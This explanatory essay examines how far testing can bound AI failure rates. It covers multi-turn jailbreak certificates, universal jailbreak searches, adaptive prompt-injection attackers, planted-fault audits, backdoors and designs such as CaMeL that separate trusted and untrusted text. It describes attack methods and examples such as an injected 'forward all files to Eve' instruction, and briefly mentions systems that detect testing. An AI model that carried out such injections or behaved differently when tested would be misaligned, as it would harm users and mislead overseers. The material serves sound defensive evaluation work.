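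An importance sampling estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. If the tester in the earlier example had made the wrong word common, the estimate would almost certainly have been zero. Importance sampling therefore depends on finding failures, as red teaming does. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that testing AI agents this way deliberately causes many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Its method instead trains agents so that the extreme-value method can forecast their worst case from a small set of tasks. During training, it divides tasks at random between the small set and a simulated deployment, so both come from the same distribution, but an attacker's tasks may come from a different one.

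### Estimating without finding a failure

Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't require an input that fails. Their main version runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records its activations just before the last layer. It splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would make the last layer output the chosen token.

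The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but the method only makes them uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. In Wu and Hilton's tests, activation extrapolation was better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Estimating the probability of failure might still help when searching for a failure is hopeless. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a given output, but if we treat the outputs as random, the probability of any particular one is about 2⁻²⁵⁶. An estimator that used a model's internal structure might similarly account for failures that no attacker could find. But it would have to detect the relevant structure, and treating an output as random could hide the kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed.

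Once developers have an estimate of the failure probability, they can train the model to make it smaller. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause failures and training on them, which is adversarial training. With activation extrapolation, developers can reduce the estimate without any failing inputs, which is why Wu and Hilton say that minimising the estimated probability generalises adversarial training. As with a weak attacker, the danger is that training can lower the estimate by making the estimator wrong instead of making the model safer.

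In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu report less favourable results for the existing methods. They point out that Wu and Hilton's scoring couldn't handle estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu used the same small models but a score that accepts zeros and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. They found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest events, while Wu and Hilton's activation method tended to overestimate.

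They also introduced a method that reaches a rare event in stages. If each of six stages keeps a tenth of the cases from the one before, the final event has probability one in a million, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of about a tenth. The method works with activations instead of text, so its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the real activations. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit.

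The new activation method generally did at least as well as the older one when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the older one did better when the scoring penalized underestimates much more. Overestimates are again the safer error, but a method that tended to overestimate in these tests isn't guaranteed to give an upper bound for the next model.

### Certificates for whole conversations

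*Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary sampling to issue statistical certificates for conversations. The researchers began with 68 harmful requests, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, language models wrote 100 related questions that seemed less harmful. The researchers defined several ways to pick a sequence of these questions at random, drew 50 conversations from each and had GPT-4o judge whether the model being tested had revealed the harmful information.

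The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the percentage of cybercrime conversations that produce a harmful answer. Each endpoint is the median over the 40 requests.

| How the questions are chosen | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with jailbreak text added | 72–94 | 3–21 |
| As a chain of related questions | 47–75 | 12–37 |
| As a chain ending close to the harmful request | 54–81 | 20–47 |
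| According to whether the model refused the last one | 54–81 | 20–47 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest lower limit in the study, more than 70 per cent, which corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. This limit applies to conversations with questions drawn at random from the 100 prepared ones, sometimes with jailbreak text added, so it doesn't estimate how often DeepSeek-R1 gives harmful answers to its users. Claude Sonnet 4's interval depended heavily on the distribution. It was lowest with the jailbreak text that worked best on DeepSeek-R1, and much higher with chains that ended close to the harmful request.

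The lower limits are more useful than the upper ones. An attacker can draw conversations from the same distribution as the tester, so if the judge is right, a lower limit of 70 per cent means that this attacker will succeed at least that often. The upper limit is unreliable because a better attacker may exceed it. The upper limits are also high because the samples are small. On chemical and biological requests, Claude's typical interval ran from 0.1 to 10.6 per cent, which corresponds to one harmful conversation in 50. Even with no harmful conversations, the upper limit would have been about 7 per cent by the same method.

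### When an attacker chooses the inputs

We can calculate how much an attacker can weaken an upper limit. Let D(x) be the probability that the tester sends input x, and A(x) the probability that the attacker does. Suppose the attacker is at most M times likelier than the tester to send any given input, so that A(x) ≤ M × D(x) for every x. Adding up over all the inputs on which the system fails gives

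attacker's success probability ≤ M × failure rate under D.

By the rule of three, if n tests find no failures, the attacker's success probability is therefore at most about 3M/n, with 95 per cent confidence. If n is 1,000,000 and M is 1,000, the upper bound is 0.3 per cent for one attempt and 30 per cent over 100 attempts.

This guarantee holds however the attacker chooses inputs within that restriction. But M can grow very quickly with the length of the text. If an attacker is only twice as likely as the tester to choose each of 20 tokens, the ratio for the whole text is 2²⁰, or about a million. With a million clean tests, the formula then gives an upper limit of about 300 per cent, which doesn't rule out any failure rate.

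The formula is no help against an attacker who always sends the same prompt, x, unless the tester would expect to send x more than three times during the test. For such an attacker, M is at least 1/D(x), so the limit is below 100 per cent only if n × D(x), the expected number of times the tester sends x, is greater than 3.

If nothing limits M, there is no bound. For example, an attacker who knows one failing prompt and can type freely into a chatbot can send that prompt every time, however rare it is under D.

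Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability. This makes M finite, but it can still be enormous. If each 20-token prompt has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the tester can show that none is harmful only by proving that the failure rate is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is not feasible with ordinary sampling. Activation methods might one day produce estimates that small, but Wu and Hilton, like Parulekar and Liu, checked theirs only down to about 10⁻⁹. Even with an estimate that small, the tester would still need to prove that the true rate is no higher.

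## Which weaker guarantees can be tested?

Testing can bound what a particular attacker will achieve with a fixed budget, but not what an unrestricted attacker will achieve. A report of such a test has to state nine things, because changing any of them could change the result. The table lists them for an invented red-team exercise.

| Part of the claim | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System version | Chatbot 4.2, with its instructions, filter and sampling settings as of 1 October |
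| Input set | English prompts of up to 2,000 tokens |
| Definition of harm | A usable method for making one of 20 listed toxins, in the opinion of two chemists |
| Attacker class | One language model, frozen after training, that revises its prompts after each answer |
| Access | Text queries only, with no view of the weights or the filter |
| Budget | 100 queries per campaign |
| Result | No success in 300 independent campaigns |
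| Confidence | 95 per cent that a new campaign would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time |
| What voids the claim | Any change to the model, instructions, filter or sampling settings |

Each campaign starts afresh with a toxin drawn at random from the list and ends with the attacker submitting its best answer, which the chemists read. Later queries in a campaign depend on earlier ones, so the independent trials are the 300 campaigns, not the 30,000 queries. If no campaign succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/300, or 1 per cent, on the success rate per campaign, at about 95 per cent confidence.

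The developer can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that a new campaign of this kind would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Ten new campaigns would produce at least one success less than 10 per cent of the time. The result doesn't support any of these sentences:

- "The chatbot can't explain how to make a toxin." The attacker may have missed a prompt that works.
- "A campaign of 1,000 queries would succeed less than 10 per cent of the time." Ten short campaigns each start from nothing, while a long one can build on what it has learned.
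- "Fewer than 1 per cent of attackers would succeed." The exercise sampled campaigns by one attacker, not different attackers.
- "The 1 per cent limit holds for each toxin." Each toxin came up about 15 times, which gives a limit of about 18 per cent for any one of them.
- "Version 4.3 is at least as safe." Nobody has tested it.

### A real claim of this kind

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, describes a test for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that work on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues had 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which combine in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer, but left out every method that adapts to the target's answers. No combination met the threshold against Claude Fable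 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

That wording is too strong. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the rule of three implies that fewer than 0.3 per cent of combinations work, so an attacker trying them at random needs more than 333 tries on average. The $14,200 is the cost of that average search. If exactly 0.3 per cent worked, an attacker would have a 26 per cent chance of finding one within the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the money. Testing twice as many combinations, with all of them failing, would also have roughly doubled the figure.

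Scoring errors make universal jailbreaks harder to detect. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated scorer with human labels, it missed 23.6 per cent of successful attacks. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent and wouldn't count as universal. In biology the scorer missed a third of successful attacks, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67 per cent on average. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four main models, including the two weakest. Misses can't fully explain this result, since the same scorer detected ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. But the human-labelled sample contained no successful attacks on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, so the miss rate for the best-defended models is unknown.

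### Attackers kept out of training

If a developer trains a model against an attacker and then tests it with the same attacker, a clean result mostly shows that the training worked. The defended versions of KataGo, for example, beat the old attackers but lost to new ones. A more informative test uses attackers the developer has not seen and lets them adapt to the finished defence. The developer can use each attacker only once, because it is no longer new after its successes have gone into training. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI deliberately held back some attacks. This would allow FAR.AI to run this kind of test later.

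Nasr and colleagues relied partly on human experts to adapt their attacks, which makes their test expensive to repeat. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates this process for prompt injection. A language model takes a ranked list of earlier injections with their success counts, guesses the type of defence, and writes a new injection. Its only feedback is whether each attempt worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set of attacks but let through 28 per cent of AutoDojo's.

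Five defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that agent, but only one of them, Progent, also withstood AutoDojo. Progent checks each action the agent proposes against a list of rules, rather than trying to recognise attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested it separately on a small open model. Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. The 2.6 per cent figure is weak evidence of robustness, because an adaptive attack that does no better than the standard one may be a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point.

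Ma and colleagues found that injections succeeded much more often when the user's request was vague. If the user asks the agent to pay a particular bill, an injected instruction to do something else is out of place. If the user asks it to do whatever an email says, the agent has no independent description of the task to compare the instruction with. A test that uses only precise requests will therefore overstate the agent's safety for people who make vague ones.

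### Planted faults

Kaur's test for a clean result requires knowing how often the attacker would find a flaw if there were one. A tester can measure this by planting flaws in copies of the system and mixing those copies with unaltered ones, without telling the attacker which is which.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether an auditor could find flaws planted in eight models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They made 24 altered copies with one flaw each, such as an underestimate of the risk for one group of patients, or a risk factor that lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and could see only the model's predictions. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging the audits beforehand. The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96 per cent). All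 three misses were of the same flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors. Because repeated runs on one model tend to agree, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 80 to 99 per cent.

A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, since an auditor who reported every possible flaw would find all the planted ones. In this study, a program could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 60 per cent of those failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real features of the model that were too small to count, but 15 per cent of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model at all.

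Suppose we think a system is equally likely to be clean or to contain one flaw of the planted kinds, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor detects 96 per cent of such flaws, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw from 50 to 4 per cent. If the detection rate is 80 per cent, the bottom of the interval, the chance falls to 17 per cent.

For natural flaws, the calculation also assumes that they are as easy to find as the planted ones. If the auditor can never find a fifth of natural flaws, the chance that a flaw is present after a clean audit is 19 per cent instead of 4, and the planted-fault test would not reveal this. Natural flaws may well be harder to find, because somebody has to think of a flaw before planting it. Liu and Yang also set a minimum effect for their reversed risk factors, and a program written with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw found all 24. An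 attacker could find every planted flaw and still have almost no chance of finding a backdoor that needs a signature.

A high detection rate for planted faults is an optimistic estimate of the rate for natural ones. A low rate is easier to interpret. If a red team misses half the weaknesses its own colleagues planted, its failure to find natural ones shouldn't reassure anybody.

### Effort to first success

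A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish between systems that all fail, but measuring the time needed to break them can. By late 2025, AISI had broken every system it tested, though the time this took had risen about 40-fold between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Davies also reported that the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours across different providers' latest models. However, the 40-fold rise compares only two models and may partly reflect the skill or luck of the people attacking them.

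Reporting the success rate at several levels of effort is better still. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, the rates would have been 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100. Some targets must therefore be much harder to attack than others. We cannot tell from these figures whether the remaining 37 per cent would ever have failed, although Narisetty and colleagues describe the failure probability as climbing towards certainty.

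If an attacker searches for 40 hours without success, the tester should record the effort as "more than 40 hours" rather than leave it out of the average. The tester should also record what the attacker knew at the start, because a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find may take the next person a minute to copy.

### Testing again after every change

An update can remove one weakness and add others. Timm and colleagues' expert-chosen attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the number of universal jailbreaks stayed about the same or rose, which a developer who retested only biology would have missed.

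Rerunning old attacks takes little effort and shows whether old weaknesses have returned, but a new version also needs testing by attackers who can adapt to it. The chance that at least one reported limit is wrong also grows with the number of releases. If a developer tests 20 releases and reports a 95 per cent confidence limit for each, the chance that all 20 limits are correct can be as low as 36 per cent when the tests are independent. To have 95 per cent confidence in the whole series, the developer needs a larger test for each release.

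### Restricting the inputs

The methods so far measure a system as it is. A developer can also redesign it so that there is less to prove.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) splits an agent into two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't act. It can pass only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list to the second model, which can act. In a shopping agent, for example, the quarantined model reduces each customer review to two whole numbers from 0 to 10, which rate how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. Whatever text the review contains, the second model can receive only one of 121 possible pairs of numbers.

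The guarantee is that no sentence from a review reaches the model that acts. A developer can check this from the format, without trusting either model. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers could encode a message. The table gives their results as percentages.

| Agent | Tasks solved, undefended | Tasks solved, defended | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, defended |
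|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0 |
| Calendar | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Bug fixing | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0 |

The first two agents succeeded as often with the defence as without it, because nearly everything they need can be expressed as a few numbers or time slots. The bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes, because a bug report often includes an explanation that can't be reduced to a file number, a line number and a category.

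An attacker can still lie within the format. Fake reviews can get a bad product a score of ten out of ten, and a false bug report can send the agent to the wrong file. The guarantee also covers only the text the developer treats as untrusted. The shopping agent reads the rest of the product page directly, and on a real site the seller may have written it.

### Limiting what the system may do

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), restricts actions more generally. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in some messages and send him a note about a meeting. A privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program to read the messages, extract the address and send the note. A quarantined model with no access to tools extracts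 the address. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the steps and labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each action, it checks those labels against written policies.

A message that reads "forward all files to Eve" can't add a fourth step, because the program already exists and the model that wrote it never receives the message. The attacker can still get the quarantined model to return Eve's address instead of Bob's. The policies are meant to catch this, for instance by preventing the program from sending private information to an address taken from an untrusted message.

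Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 per cent of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as much text. They also report that no attack of the kinds CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks in the benchmark. The two accounts are consistent if the attacks that succeeded were of other kinds.

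The loss in practice is probably larger than seven percentage points. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing something new. It introduces 60 tasks that all require this, such as a purchase where the checkout page requires the user to log in first. Defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, were far less useful on these tasks. Progent also lost much of its usefulness, because it is hard to write accurate rules when an agent has many tools.

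*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to write instructions for everything that might appear there. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with four in AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57 per cent of the best unrestricted agents' performance. An attacker couldn't add steps but could influence which branch the agent took. For example, if the plan included a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could send the agent to a malicious website. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies on data, because it is hard to write a policy that separates good clicks from bad ones.

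These designs also treat the user as trustworthy. They protect the user from instructions hidden in other people's text, but they don't protect the public from a user who asks for help making a weapon. The protection also fails when an honest user pastes an attacker's text into the request.

### Checking each output

Suppose a model proposes work schedules for a hospital, and a short program rejects any schedule in which a nurse works more than 12 hours or a ward has no nurse. The developer then doesn't need to prove anything about the model. It is enough to prove that

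for every output y, if the checker accepts y, then y is not harmful,

and that nothing leaves the system without passing the checker. The claim still covers infinitely many inputs, but it now depends on a program that a person can read. If the model's schedules are bad, the hospital gets no schedule, which is a loss of usefulness but not a violation of the rules.

Nikolaou and colleagues do something similar with CaMeL's plans. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns each plan into a finite automaton whose states are the points in the program, then uses an existing tool to check every path through it against rules, such as never disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks a rule, the tool returns that path as a counterexample and the model revises its plan. No tests are necessary because the checker has the automaton's full description. A rejected plan does no damage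 because none of its actions have run.

The check assumes that a loop may repeat any number of times, so it doesn't miss violations on later repetitions, but it also blocks some safe plans. The guarantee depends on the translation into an automaton being correct, the tools doing what their names suggest, and the rules being the right ones. CaMeLoT can use a language model to turn a user's request into formal rules, and another step rejects malformed rules. But a well-formed rule can still mean something other than what the user wanted, and the checker will then check the plan against that mistaken rule.

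For a chatbot's prose, it is hard to write a checker at all. A program can confirm that an answer doesn't contain a certain password verbatim, but no one has written a short program that recognises every usable set of instructions for making a toxin. If the checker is another language model, it needs the same testing as the chatbot.

### What do AI-written proofs change?

Output checking already works on a very large scale in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the communities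 certified it the next day after several independent checks. Nobody could have read the proof in that time, but nobody had to trust Claude, because a mistake in any step would have made the check fail.

This suggests that writing proofs may soon stop being the main obstacle to verifying ordinary software. A developer could ask a model to prove that CaMeL's interpreter never takes an action without checking the policies, or that a filter never releases a forbidden string. Both statements are precise, and both programs are far simpler than the mathematics in the Riemann proof. AI might also find better proofs about particular neural networks, because the hardness results for transformers concern the worst case.

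There is no agreed formal statement of "this chatbot never gives harmful advice", whereas mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says even though no one has proved it. If a developer writes a statement that leaves out some kinds of harm, Lean will accept a valid proof of it, and the chatbot may still cause those harms. A better prover also can't help when the statement is false, and the claim that no input produces a harmful answer is usually false for current chatbots.

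### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI should have to provide quantitative guarantees of this general kind. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. For an insulin pump, these might be a model of how blood sugar responds to a dose, the range it must stay in, and a proof that the pump's controller keeps it there with a stated probability.

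Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the weakness of testing. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results are also a reliable guide to deployment only if deployment resembles the test, and it may not if the system can tell when somebody is testing it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This comparison is better evidence for the value of theory than for the value of proof, because engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections.

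They accept that testing can support modest guarantees. In their example, a car that drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. Even this guarantee is optimistic, since the rule of three gives an upper limit of three failures per million miles.

Critics doubt that the world model can be built. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a mathematical description of the world, not to the world itself, and that the most serious threats are too complex to describe accurately enough for a proof. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a far better model of the human body than any that exists.

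Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal contains a partial answer. The world model doesn't have to be exact if it allows for every effect that might occur. That could work well for an insulin pump, where such a cautious model still permits most useful doses. But for a system that designs new molecules, a model that allows for everything we don't know about the body would reject nearly every molecule.

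They also concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning them from data. Learning a specification would avoid having to define harm explicitly, but the developer would then have to show that a specification learned from finitely many examples is correct for all the others, which is as hard to establish by testing as the original safety claim.
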